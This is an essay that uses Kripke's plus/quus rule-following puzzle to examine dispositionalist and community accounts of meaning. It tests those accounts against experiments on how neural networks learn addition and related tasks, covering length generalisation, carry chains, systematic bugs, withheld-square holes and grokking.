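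In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren published a defence of dispositions against both objections, which Guardo explains clearly. For a small sum such as 2 + 2, a person has a *simple* disposition to give the answer straight off. Most people have no answer ready for 1,091 + 2,906, but they would get to 3,997 by adding column by column. Warren calls this a *complex* disposition. For very long numbers a person has neither kind, because she would die before she finished. But for each column she still has a disposition to add the two digits, deal with the carry and write down the result. Warren calls this set of linked dispositions a *composite* disposition to give the sum.

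Guardo describes someone who adds so slowly that he will die before reaching the fourteenth column of a fifteen-digit sum, where the digits are 1 and 3. Even so, he is certainly disposed to add 1 and 3. An ordinary brain is enough for any single step, so we don't have to imagine him with a larger one. Guardo thinks this is a promising answer to the finitude objection.

To deal with error, Warren restricts which dispositions count. He holds that someone means plus by "+" if she has a *general* disposition to give the sum *stably* in *normal* conditions. A disposition is general if she acts that way in the overwhelming majority of relevant situations. An answer is stable if checking and rechecking tends to produce it again. Conditions are normal if nothing inside or outside her interferes with her thinking, which excludes being drunk or exhausted. *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts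 of semantic content* (Berg 2025) quotes Warren on a man who forgets to carry the 1 in the 17th step of a long sum. Warren says the man has made a mistake rather than correctly computed the quum, because in normal conditions he reliably carries the 1 at that step.

Guardo objects that Warren has no way to justify the restriction. The same person is now disposed both to give the sum when she is sober and perhaps to give some other number when she is drunk, and Warren needs a reason why only the sober disposition determines what "+" means. Saying that the sober disposition produces the right answers would be circular, because the dispositions were supposed to settle which answers are right. At most, Guardo says, Warren has shown that *if* correct use is the use we are disposed to make in his conditions, then we aren't hopelessly wrong about most of our words. He hasn't shown that this is what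 correct use is. Guardo doesn't think this demand is unusually strict, since neuroscientists who identify general knowledge with facts about the neocortex can give reasons for choosing that part of the brain, such as what happens to patients with damage to it.

Berg objects that Warren tries to screen errors out, when the task is to explain what makes them errors. Warren admits that some mistakes may happen even in normal conditions. Berg asks what makes them mistakes if dispositions in normal conditions set the standard.

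Berg also argues that the stability condition admits functions it should exclude. Suppose that "+" means quus on prime-numbered attempts at a sum (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and so on) and plus on all the others. The prime-numbered attempts make up 25 of the first 100 but under 8% of the first million, and their share keeps shrinking towards zero. Someone who always answers 68 + 57 with 125 departs from this function only on the prime-numbered attempts, so she meets the stability condition for it as well as for plus.

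A network may be reliable on single columns but not on whole sums. The easy case is when its slips are occasional and independent. With 99% accuracy per column, it would correctly answer only about 4 in 100,000 sums of thousand-digit numbers. On Warren's view, it could still have a composite disposition to give the thousand-digit sum, because it has a general disposition to get each step right. A careful person with a pencil also slips occasionally, and we still think that she means plus.

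The harder case is a network that handles any single column correctly, in all two hundred combinations of digits and incoming carry, but reliably gets 21-digit sums wrong when it has to answer at once. Whether it has a composite disposition to add depends on what links the steps. A person finishes one column and begins the next until something stops her. If a program fed the network one column at a time and passed on the carries, the network's steps would be linked too, and it would arrive at the sum. Given the whole problem, it produces a different number. So it has something like a composite disposition to give the sum and a simple disposition to give another answer, which again raises Guardo's question of which one counts.

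Warren's conditions were meant for people, and they give strange results when applied to neural networks. If a network always picks its most probable answer, its errors are stable, so rechecking will never correct them.

The idea of normal conditions raises a bigger problem. To explain why oxygen doesn't count as interference with our thinking, Warren appeals to the conditions in which our cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. The nearest equivalent for a network is its training. If it trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, adding 21-digit numbers is abnormal, and its failure there doesn't count against its meaning plus. But then only the shorter sums count, and they can't distinguish plus from $\text{quus}_{20}$ because the two functions agree on them.

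Warren could reply that the network carried out the column steps in training, and that a composite disposition made of those steps reaches past 20 digits. This works only if the network treats column 21 as it treats column 3, and with absolute position encoding it may not. Whether a particular network has the composite disposition is therefore partly an empirical question. Experiments on longer sums bear on this answer to the sceptic because they can show that Warren's candidate for the meaning-fixing fact is missing. Even if the network has the disposition, Guardo's objection still applies.

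### Correction by other people

Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual that settles what she means. On the view he attributes to Wittgenstein, we may say that Jones means addition by "+" when enough of her answers agree with ours, especially the simple ones. Her wrong answers mustn't often be bizarre, like 5 for 68 + 57, and should look like slips in a procedure we share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why such talk is useful with the example of someone who wants to buy five apples and needs a grocer who goes on in the same way as other people.

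Berg notes that community accounts at least supply a criterion of correctness, which is agreement with what others say. Ann's 126,217 is wrong on this view because the rest of us say 1,026,217. The criterion is less helpful when everyone would make the same mistake. Boghossian's example is a cow that looks like a horse. If the whole community would call it a horse, the community seems to be wrong, but nobody is left to disagree. Boghossian has also argued that the view undermines itself. "Only say that Jones means addition if she agrees with us" is a norm, and if there are no facts about which norms people follow, there is no fact about whether anyone complies with this one.

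Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that the resemblance between adjusting a network's parameters after wrong answers and correcting a child is misleading. In his view, training signals change a network, but following a rule requires a place in a practice where others can challenge you, ask for your reasons and hold you to what you said. In exchanges with language models, only the humans have such a place. A machine can therefore match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition. Fenoglio adds that no behaviour could prove that a machine follows the rule, because rule-following depends on a system's standing among others, not its abilities. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that standing.

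If Fenoglio is right, failures on longer sums are irrelevant to whether a network follows the rule, because a flawless network wouldn't follow it either. But this test is stricter than Kripke's. In his remarks about Jones, he mentions her answers and her apparent procedure but doesn't require her to defend them. We also often correct children before they can give reasons for anything. Perhaps the difference is that we expect a child to become a full participant later.

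A more specific shortcoming of training labels is that they cover only sums within the training range. A child's lessons also cover sums only up to some length, but if she gets a longer sum wrong years later, someone can tell her, and she can look for her mistake.

Users come closer to providing this kind of correction. Someone who notices a wrong total can reject it and tell the model why. If the model's parameters are fixed, the complaint affects only the rest of that conversation, although a developer may collect such complaints and use them to train the next version. It isn't obvious whether such retraining counts as correcting one speaker over time or replacing a speaker with a better one. The small networks in addition experiments usually have no users. Researchers score their answers on long sums but don't use the scores in training, so the correction takes place among the researchers.

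The experiments are still relevant to Kripke's remarks about Jones, because the *kind* of mistake matters there. If a network answered 5 to every 21-digit sum, a community would have as much reason to deny that it was adding as it would if a person did the same. If it got 20 digits right and dropped one carry, people would be more inclined to say that it was adding and had slipped. Researchers have to look at a real network's wrong answers to find out which description fits it.

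## What networks answer beyond the training range

A network that fails on 21-digit sums might be following another rule, getting nearly every digit right with an occasional slip, or writing numbers that have little to do with the sum. Exact-match scoring gives zero in all three cases. Researchers who study children's arithmetic face the same problem when a pupil's answers are all marked wrong, and they use a fairly strict standard for deciding that the pupil has learned a wrong rule.

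### Slips and bugs

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, described a computer system meant to explain why a pupil makes a mistake, not just mark it. Similar systems later analysed the work of thousands of pupils, mostly in subtraction. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, state the standard they used. A pupil has a bug if a single wrong procedure predicts, across a whole test, which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of each wrong answer. Slips are mistakes that no such procedure predicts.

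Suppose that two pupils do the same four sums:

| Sum | Right answer | First pupil | Second pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 + 52 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| 47 + 38 | 85 | 715 | 85 |
| 126 + 57 | 183 | 1713 | 183 |
| 268 + 175 | 443 | 31313 | 433 |

The first pupil has a bug. He writes each column's total in full instead of carrying. In 47 + 38, the tens make 7 and the units make 15, so he writes 715. This procedure explains his one right answer and his three wrong ones, and it predicts that he will answer 713 to 64 + 19. The second pupil made a slip in the last sum, where she forgot to carry from the units column after carrying correctly in the two sums before it.

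The first pupil's procedure agrees with addition whenever no column reaches 10. If all the sums in his lessons had been like 34 + 52, they would have fitted both his procedure and addition, so his bug would be quus-like. Real children may develop bugs in a similar way. Brown and VanLehn discuss a bug in which a pupil borrows in every column of a subtraction, and they quote a suggestion that such pupils may have had a run of examples that always required borrowing.

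Brown and VanLehn also theorize that bugs come from gaps in a pupil's procedure. When he reaches a step he can't carry out, such as taking 1 from 0, he improvises a patch that lets him continue, and the patch may be wrong. Pupils often took tests that contained problems they hadn't yet learned to do. A network trained on five-digit sums is in a comparable position when it gets a sixth column, since it has to output something there.

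The standard is hard to meet even in studies of children. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that the diagnostic programs failed on about half of the children they analysed. So failure to find a rule behind a set of errors is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Researchers have an advantage with networks, because they can collect as many answers as they like from the same network without tiring it or teaching it anything.

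### Accuracy just past the longest training sums

Barman and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on sums written as ordinary text. Each model trained on 50,000 examples, with numbers of up to 6 digits for the three smallest models and up to 15, 20 and 30 digits for the others. They tested the models on new sums within the training range, on numbers one or two digits longer, and on numbers three or four digits longer, using 2,000 sums in each test and averaging the results over three random initializations. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, scored 94.44% within that range, 0.10% at 16 and 17 digits, and 0% at 18 and 19.

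A repeat of the experiment added extra structure for handling numbers. The table gives the percentage of sums each model got exactly right, first with plain text and then with the added structure.

| Model | Longest training numbers | Plain: in range | Plain: 1–2 digits more | Plain: 3–4 digits more | Structured: in range | Structured: 1–2 digits more | Structured: 3–4 digits more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
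| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 59.0 | 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

Quus with a digit limit agrees with addition on every sum within the limit. Only one of these twelve entries gets every in-range sum right, and GPT-2 small, with plain text, gets more than two thirds of them wrong. So most of these networks compute neither plus nor $\text{quus}_n$, even on short numbers. They could still have learned a quus-like function in the wider sense, since a network can fit all 50,000 of its training examples and still get new sums of the same length wrong.

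The exception is OPT-125M with added structure, which made no mistakes in the range test. But it also got 59% of seven- and eight-digit sums right, so it didn't simply stop adding at the sixth digit. (That figure combines the two lengths. The network may do well at seven digits and badly at eight.)

Barman and colleagues added structure in two ways. For the three smallest models, they replaced each number in the prompt with a single token whose vector encoded the number's value. They also built a separate decoder that received the digits of both numbers arranged by column and wrote the answer starting from the units. For the larger models, they kept the text but added numerical features to the digits' vectors. During training, they also rewarded the network for internal states that could be used to predict properties such as the answer's length and the carries. This method raised Qwen3-0.6B's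 accuracy at 23 and 24 digits from zero to 10%, and an Abacus-style position encoding raised it to 34%.

The three small models are different networks with different pretraining, and their in-range scores on plain text varied from 30% to 95%. With the column decoder, their scores were within one percentage point of each other on seven- and eight-digit sums, and again on nine- and ten-digit sums. This suggests that how they continue past six digits depends more on the decoder than on the language model behind it.

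Barman and colleagues also looked for the sum inside Llama-3.2-1B using a linear probe, a simple model that learns to read a piece of information from a network's internal vectors. At the point where the answer begins, the probe recovered the last digit of the first number 87% of the time and of the second number 98% of the time, but the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. After the model's extra numerical training, the probe recovered the last digit of the sum 84.8% of the time, but the model still got only 0.1% of 18- and 19-digit sums right.

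They conclude that better internal information about numbers isn't enough for stable extension to longer ones. The probe supports this less than it seems to, because it used numbers from 0 to 999, far inside the model's 15-digit training range. It can't show whether the model still held the last digit of the sum internally when adding 18-digit numbers. The low figure for the plain model also doesn't show that it never computed the last digit, because a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, and a network may work out some digits only as it writes them.

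Accuracy drops very steeply in the experiment. But Barman and colleagues don't classify the wrong answers, so their results are compatible with either a definite rule for 16-digit numbers or no rule at all.

### Different continuations of the same training

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that networks with the same training go wrong in different ways on longer sums. If short sums had taught them one particular quus-like function, they should have gone wrong in the same way. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 30 million sums with numbers of up to 40 digits, written with the units first and a symbol next to each digit to mark its column. The best network got more than 98% of sums right with 100-digit numbers, which are 2.5 times as long as the longest in its training.

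Ten networks trained on the same examples in the same order differed only in their random starting parameters. All ten reached almost zero training error and perfect scores within the training range, but their scores on longer sums varied widely. Of the ten runs in the analysis of errors on 100-digit sums, two had scored close to zero.

The order of the training examples also mattered. Zhou and colleagues trained networks from three sets of starting parameters, using five orderings of the data for each. Networks with the same starting parameters often did very differently on long sums when the order changed, though some starting parameters gave similar results in every order.

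Networks trained on the same finite set of sums learned different functions. Only the starting parameters and the order of the examples varied, so we know roughly what made the difference in each case, but neither factor has anything to do with addition. A person who learned plus rather than quus because her teacher set the exercises in a lucky order would be in an odd position, especially if she couldn't tell from her own record that she had been lucky.

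A network's answers to longer sums can also change within a single training run. The networks got nearly perfect scores on 30-digit sums early on, but their accuracy on 90-digit sums kept changing, and in some runs it jumped suddenly even though the training range stayed the same. So a network can pass through several functions that agree on short sums, and tests on 30-digit sums alone wouldn't reveal the change.

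Training on longer sums helped a great deal. The best networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits didn't get past 10 digits. With training on up to 20 digits they reached about 25, with up to 30 they reached 45, and with up to 40 they reached 100. Zhou and colleagues gave the networks trained on the shortest numbers the most examples, 120 million in all, so a lack of examples doesn't explain why those networks did worst. Larger networks didn't reliably do better. A network with 5 million parameters got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than one with 268 million.

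### Which digits go wrong

Zhou and colleagues also found that more than 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit, leaving out the two runs that had failed almost completely. Averaged over the runs, the errors were spread across all digit positions, although some versions of the network tended to err at particular positions. Errors were about as common without a carry as with one. The researchers found nothing systematic in these networks' mistakes and suggest that momentary failures of attention might cause them.

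Independent slips would produce a pattern much like this. If a network gets 80% of 100-digit sums right and its errors fall on digits at random, about 89% of its wrong answers should have exactly one wrong digit. The match is good evidence for the execution account, at least for the successful networks. Some hidden regularity may determine which sums go wrong, but we don't need one to explain the figures.

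Networks with other position encodings failed differently. They couldn't find where the sum started or ended, and they stopped writing too soon. Since these networks write the units first, stopping early leaves off the leading digits. A network that added 734,812 and 291,405 but stopped after five correct digits would give 26,217 instead of 1,026,217. A network that always stopped at the longest length it had trained on would have a bug by Brown and VanLehn's standard, and a very quus-like one. Zhou and colleagues describe the early stopping as systematic but don't report whether the digits before it were right.

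They found a third kind of error in networks trained on 10-digit sums without the column symbols. On 11-digit sums, these networks often added digits from neighbouring columns. In 352 + 416, for example, a network might add the 2 to the 1 instead of the 6 and write 3 in the units place. To prevent this, the researchers rearranged the sums so that each pair of digits stood side by side. The networks then wrote their results one place away from the correct position in the answer.

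These errors suggest that the network can still do the adding on 11 digits but has trouble finding the digits, as McLeish and colleagues supposed. Whether the errors count as a bug depends on how regular they are. If the network always shifted by one column, we could predict every digit it wrote, but if it shifted only in some columns of some sums, we'd need to know which ones to predict its answers.

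Missed carries seem to play little part in these results, but the tests used random sums, which hardly ever contain a long chain of carries.

### Long chains of carries

The Neural GPU, a design slightly older than the transformer, did better than Barman's or Zhou's networks on long random numbers. It repeats the same few operations as many times as there are symbols in the input, so longer numbers get more computation. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits (binary digits), tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits, and found no errors. But only a few of the 729 Neural GPUs they trained, with different settings and random seeds, worked on 2,000-bit numbers. An ordinary recurrent network, trained with the same techniques, got 73% of 25-bit sums right and none at 100 bits.

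A network that makes no mistakes on sums a hundred times the training length may still fail when a carry has to travel a long way. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) tested networks on such sums. The networks got over 99% of random sums right on numbers much longer than those in training, but typically failed when a carry had to pass through more than about 20 binary places. In decimal, most became unreliable after about six places.

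Price and colleagues trained the decimal version 1,121 times with different random seeds. For each network, they measured how many successive carries it could handle before it got more than half the sums wrong. For 94% of the networks, the limit was between seven and nine. Almost all the others managed at least 33, and the best reached 112. From this spread, they estimated that it would take around 200 million attempts to find, by luck, a network that could carry across 1,000 digits.

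Random tests would almost never reveal the limit. A carry travels through eight columns beyond the one where it starts only if the two digits in each of those columns total exactly 9, and the chance of that is one in 100 million. Even in a sum of two random 100-digit numbers, where such a chain could begin in many places, the chance of finding one is less than one in two million. But it is easy to write a sum that contains one, such as 44,444,444,444 + 55,555,555,556, where the carry passes through all eleven columns. Most of these networks would probably get that sum wrong, although they can add numbers nine times as long.

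These networks come close to a real case of quus, but they depart from addition when a carry has to pass through too many digits, whereas Kripke's function does so when the numbers are too big. The networks therefore add some huge numbers correctly but fail on some much smaller ones.

The threshold seems to arise because the networks learn to carry about as far as their random training examples require. At any given place in a sum, a run of 20 carries in binary is about as rare as a run of six in decimal, roughly one in a million. When Price and colleagues added sums with long carries to the training data, which used 20-digit numbers, the networks usually handled runs of 20 carries but still failed on runs of 30.

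Defenders of the execution account can't attribute these errors to a fixed number of layers, because the Neural GPU gets more steps when the numbers are longer. Perhaps the signal that represents the carry weakens a little in each column until the network loses it. That would be a failure of execution in one sense, but it would also give the network a limit, and someone who knew the limit could predict which sums it would get wrong. Price and colleagues don't report the digits of the network's wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the errors would meet the other half of Brown and VanLehn's standard.

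When multiplying, the networks give some wrong answers that look like noise. One network multiplied 2 by 1 correctly when each was a single digit, but with 99 zeros in front of each number, it produced a long string with 176666666666885 in the middle. Networks with different seeds failed on different products of this kind, but they all failed on long carries.

### Errors that follow a rule

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, found transformers whose errors do meet the standard, on a more complicated task than addition. The task comes from the Collatz sequence, a famous puzzle in number theory. It starts with an odd number $n$ and has two loops:

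1. Replace $n$ with $(3n + 1)/2$, and repeat until the result is even.
2. Halve the result, and repeat until it is odd.

From 53, the first loop gives 80 after one step. The second loop halves 80 four times, to 40, 20, 10 and then 5, which is the answer. The number of times each loop runs depends on the starting number.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 small transformers on about 300 million examples each, with starting numbers up to a trillion. Each network read and wrote numbers in a different base, from 2 to 57. The best networks, in bases 16, 24 and 32, got 99.7% right, and the worst, in base 3, got 25%. In most of the odd bases, around 70% of the wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by a small power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8.

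The base-27 network got 71% of its answers right. When the first loop ran once, the network was correct as long as the second loop needed no more than three halvings. When it needed more, the network answered as though it had halved only three times. From 21, for example, the first loop gives 32, which needs five halvings to reach 1, so this rule predicts 4 instead of 1. When the first loop ran twice, the limit was two halvings, and when it ran three or four times, the limit was one. On inputs beyond these limits, 99% of the network's answers matched the rule's predictions. Including the correct answers, the rule accounts for 93% of all the network's answers.

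Networks in even bases had a similar bug. The right answer is always odd, which in an even base means it ends in an odd digit, and these networks had learned to end their answers that way. Stopping the halvings too soon should give an even number, but the networks output an odd number very close to it instead. In more than a fifth of the base-26 network's errors, the answer was cut short by about one digit.

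Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks had learned the arithmetic but got the number of repetitions wrong. The networks used the longest loop they had learned so far, similar to the patches Brown and VanLehn describe in children. As with the network that adds only the last five digits, one could call this either correct arithmetic with a faulty control mechanism or a different function.

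Though these errors are a clear case of a bug, the function behind them isn't quus-like. Quus is a puzzle because it fits everything in the learner's past, but the training examples repeatedly contradicted this network's rule. The test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers. One starting number in 16 needs a single step of the first loop and at least four halvings, so the base-27 network must have trained on nearly 19 million examples of a kind that it went on getting wrong.

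## What happens when examples are removed inside the range

A network may fail on longer numbers because it was not trained on the extra digit positions. Hu and colleagues ruled this out by keeping the numbers short and withholding examples from the middle of the range.

### A hole in the grid

The main experiment used all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which form a grid of 10,000 pairs. Hu and colleagues held out for testing the 441 sums in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. These form a square centered on 50 + 50, so they call the method Leave-Square-Out. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the remaining sums. Each number from 40 to 60 still appeared many times in training, but only paired with numbers below 40 or above 60.

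In a control experiment, GPT-2 fine-tuned on a random 70% of the grid got all the remaining sums right. When the square was removed instead, the model had more training data (over 95% of the grid) but did much worse on the withheld sums. It could handle those near the edge of the square but failed further in.

Hu and colleagues tried squares in three random locations, with sides between 20 and 40, and found holes in all of them. GPT-2 got everything right in a square with a side of 10, but its accuracy fell as they enlarged the square to 20, 30 and 40. GPT-2-medium, which has almost three times as many parameters, generally did better on the larger squares but still had holes. GPT-2 also had holes when they extended the numbers to 199 and then to 499, with bigger squares to match. Because the numbers in the square might have become rarer in training than the others, they repeated examples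 until the counts were even, and the hole remained.

Other groups have seen parts of this pattern. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a small transformer solved single-digit problems missing from its training, such as 5 + 7, but failed on numbers slightly outside its training range. *FANformer* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated Leave-Square-Out with a newer model, OLMo-1B, on the formula a + 2b + 3 and on modular addition, in which totals wrap round like hours on a clock. The model got nearly all the training examples right, but almost none of those in the middle of the left-out square.

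The hole resembles the region above Kripke's threshold because it contains no training examples and the learned function departs from addition there. A sceptic could define a function that equals a + b except in the withheld square, where both numbers lie between 45 and 55, and every training example would fit it. But the hole is surrounded by correct sums, while Kripke's person has examples only below the threshold, so filling in the hole should be easier than extending addition past the threshold.

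The execution account does not easily explain this result. The sum 50 + 51 has the same number of digits as 70 + 71 and the same single carry, and GPT-2 gets it right after training on a random sample of the grid. The failed sums differ from the others in that the model had no training examples near them.

### Triangles along the carry boundaries

Hu and colleagues then had GPT-2 write out a scratchpad that adds the digits column by column before giving the answer. Accuracy rose a lot for squares with a side of 20 or more. The remaining failures formed triangles instead of a hole in the middle, and the triangles' long sides ran along the lines where a carry begins. With a side of 20, the model got almost nothing right in two triangles.

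One contains 47 + 48 and the other contains 57 + 58. The steps show why:

| Sum | Units step | Tens step | Does the tens step occur in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 + 43 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 | 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 | Yes, in units columns |
| 47 + 48 | 7 + 8 + 0 = 15 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 | No |
| 57 + 58 | 7 + 8 + 0 = 15 | 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 | No |

The third number in each step is the incoming carry. The units column never has one, so 4 + 4 + 1 can occur only in the tens column, when both numbers are in the forties. The removed square contains every such pair, so this step never appears in training. The square also contains every pair in the fifties, so no training example adds 5 and 5 in the tens column, which would send a carry to the hundreds.

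Hu and colleagues conclude that the model repeats steps it has seen and can't generalize them, even when the procedure is written out. This fits Dziri and colleagues' proposal that transformers match pieces of a calculation to pieces from training.

### Missing facts or missing neighbours

But column addition relies on facts like 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. By Hu and colleagues' own definition, a network can reason by rule and still fail if its training didn't cover what the rule requires. A person who had never seen this sum could work it out from 4 + 4 = 8, but only because she also knows how to add 1 to a total. The triangles may show that the model lacks that knowledge, rather than a rule for adding columns.

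The same problem affects the models that answer directly. Of the 441 withheld sums, 400 have both numbers in the forties or fifties. These require adding pairs of tens digits (4 and 4, 4 and 5, or 5 and 5) that no training example adds in that column. In the square with a side of 10, all these pairs still occur in training, and GPT-2 made no mistakes.

A larger model provides better evidence for this explanation. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B from scratch on base 9 addition, with numbers up to 699 in decimal. They withheld sums in which both numbers fell between 341 and 516 in base 9, a square with a side of 140 in decimal. This completely removes only one pair of leading digits, 4 and 4, and they report that the model usually failed when both numbers began with 4. It answered 400 + 401 with 501 instead of 801, 400 + 402 with 502, and 400 + 403 with 503. The last two digits are right,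 but the first digit, which depends on the missing fact about 4 + 4, is wrong. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to 400 being close to 388, the number just before it in base 9, but the missing fact seems a simpler explanation.

This model's training examples must have included 4 + 4 many times in the other two columns, so the model seems to have learned the facts for the leading column separately. A network that learns each column separately on five-digit sums has no facts for a sixth column. The hole and the failure on longer numbers could then have the same cause.

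But the lack of close neighbours explains some of the results better than missing facts do. GPT-2 got sums near the edge of the square right, including ones that need the missing pairs of tens digits. It also had a hole when the numbers went up to 199 and the square had a side of 40. That square can't remove any column fact, because each tens digit occurs in two sets of numbers a hundred apart, as in 47 and 147. With a side of 10, the scratchpad models did worse than the models that answered directly, although every step they needed occurred in training.

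Tokenization may be part of the reason. GPT-2's vocabulary has a single token for each two-digit number, so when it answers directly, it doesn't receive 47 as a 4 and a 7. It has to learn from examples that 47 and 147 share digits, whereas Llama-2 receives the digits one by one.

Whether a hole appears can depend on the symbols, even when the arithmetic is the same. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama-2-7B on base-9 sums, they found no obvious hole. When they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA, the hole came back. They infer that pretraining gives a model biases that suit particular tasks and notations, rather than a general ability to learn rules.

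They also deny that the absence of a hole shows reasoning by rule. The model may depend on examples elsewhere in the grid or have seen base-9 sums in pretraining, and its accuracy fell from 92% on four-digit sums to 51% on six-digit ones. These points are reasonable, but they mean that the test can provide evidence for reasoning from cases and not against it.

The result for GPT-3.5 is even harder to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' conclusion. They fine-tuned it on base-9 sums with numbers up to 699 in decimal and withheld 18.5% of the grid. The model got 97.5% of the withheld sums right, compared with 99.98% after training on a random 70% of the grid. Hu and colleagues call the remaining errors a hole. But about two thirds of the withheld sums have a pair of leading digits that never occur together in the fine-tuning data, and the model must have got the great majority of those right,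 so it relied very little, if at all, on similar examples from fine-tuning.

Dong and colleagues removed the hole by changing the network. Their FANformer adds sine and cosine functions to the attention layers, which makes repeating patterns easier to represent. After the same fine-tuning as OLMo-1B, it had no obvious hole on either task. They take this to mean that it has a stronger tendency to learn underlying rules. It may also be that the functions happen to suit these tasks, since modular addition repeats by definition and the last digits of ordinary numbers repeat every ten. Either way, two networks filled the same gap differently, and the examples can't be what made the difference. (The two models also had separate pretraining, which may have contributed.)

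### Learning a rule and using it

Leave-Square-Out changes the training data, so it produces a different network. It shows that GPT-2 needed examples from the middle of the grid to *learn* those sums, but not that a GPT-2 that has learned them relies on similar cases when it answers. Similarly, a child may need a lesson on carrying to learn how to carry, but doesn't add by remembering the lesson afterwards.

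Hu and colleagues came closer to testing use. They kept GPT-3.5's parameters fixed and prompted it with ten worked examples of three-digit addition in base 9, five of them close variants of the test sum and five random. For all 14 sums they tested, removing the similar examples did more harm than removing the random ones. But GPT-3.5 could rarely add in base 9 without examples, so it was still picking up the task from the prompt.

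Modular addition is a better place to look for the difference, because networks sometimes learn an exact method for it. Small networks often get every training pair right long before they do well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. Hu and colleagues cite studies of transformers that, after grokking, represent each number as an angle and add the angles. This method treats all pairs alike, so a network that had fully learned it would also add the removed pairs correctly. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives another reason to think such networks aren't just matching cases. It shows that modular addition is fundamentally hard for kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity to the training examples. Networks that stop behaving like kernel methods during training can generalize far better.

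Most grokking experiments train on a random sample of the pairs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 20% of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97, and reports that networks trained on larger fractions generalize without the delay. Hu and colleagues instead trained five small transformers on addition modulo 59 with a 16-by-16 square of pairs withheld, about 8% of the total. The same kind of transformer reached 100% accuracy when trained on a random 80% of the pairs. When trained on the 92% outside the square, the transformers became more accurate on the withheld pairs after fitting their training data, as in grokking, but that accuracy stayed well below their training accuracy, and holes appeared again.

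So the missing square seems to have kept these networks from fully learning the exact method. This is important evidence about learning, because a network can train on nearly all the pairs and still fail to learn a rule that other networks learn from fewer. We can't infer much from it about how the successful networks compute their answers.

How well a network generalizes depends on which pairs are missing as well as how many. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) studied addition modulo 53 and left out one of each mirror pair, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. With half of the remaining pairs in training, the best test accuracy was 85%. Leaving out all pairs with certain differences between the two numbers had no effect by itself, but it prevented grokking when the mirror pairs were also left out. With 80% in training, test accuracy reached 98.4%.

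*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) finds that accuracy on new problems also depends on how many different integers the training set contains. With few, it rises slowly over tens of thousands of steps, and with many, it rises at about the same time as training accuracy. Leave-Square-Out removes only combinations of integers and keeps every integer in the training set, so a shortage of different integers can't explain the errors on the removed combinations.

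Structured gaps don't always prevent a network from learning the rule. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) prove that a simple network with one hidden layer can go from zero to perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, using a structured split of nearly half the grid instead of a random one. The proof requires specially constructed starting parameters, and they don't show that training from ordinary random parameters would give the same result.

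### A missing entry that similarity gets wrong

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tests whether transformers can only predict new cases from their similarity to old ones, as some people conclude from results like Hu and colleagues'. The test uses a task on which similarity gives the wrong answer. The task is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and change together in steps. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if the three-cell pattern made up of itself and its two neighbours contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. This rule is known as XOR.

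There are eight possible patterns. Gray hid the result for one of them, so the network got no feedback on any cell where that pattern came up. Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, which gives 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell (110, 101 and 011) all give 0. The three that differ in two cells give 1, and 000 gives 0. Now let the seven visible patterns vote on the answer, with a weight $w(d)$ for a pattern that differs in $d$ cells, and let closer patterns count at least as much as more distant ones. The balance of votes in favour of the right answer is

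$$-3w(1) + 3w(2) - w(3) \leq 0$$

so the vote never favours it. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods of interpolation, which all score 0% on the hidden pattern.

The network did get indirect evidence about the hidden cells. Gray trained a two-layer transformer to predict four steps in a row, feeding its predicted probabilities from each step into the next. A wrong value for a hidden cell would therefore spoil later predictions for visible cells, where the network got feedback. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two steps are enough to determine every hidden value.

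Gray counts a run as successful if it reaches at least 70% accuracy on the hidden pattern. After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. For the six patterns with no successes, Gray then ran 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Four of these patterns succeeded in all ten runs, and the other two succeeded in three and four runs. The best networks reached 100% accuracy, and Gray found that two of them were computing XOR.

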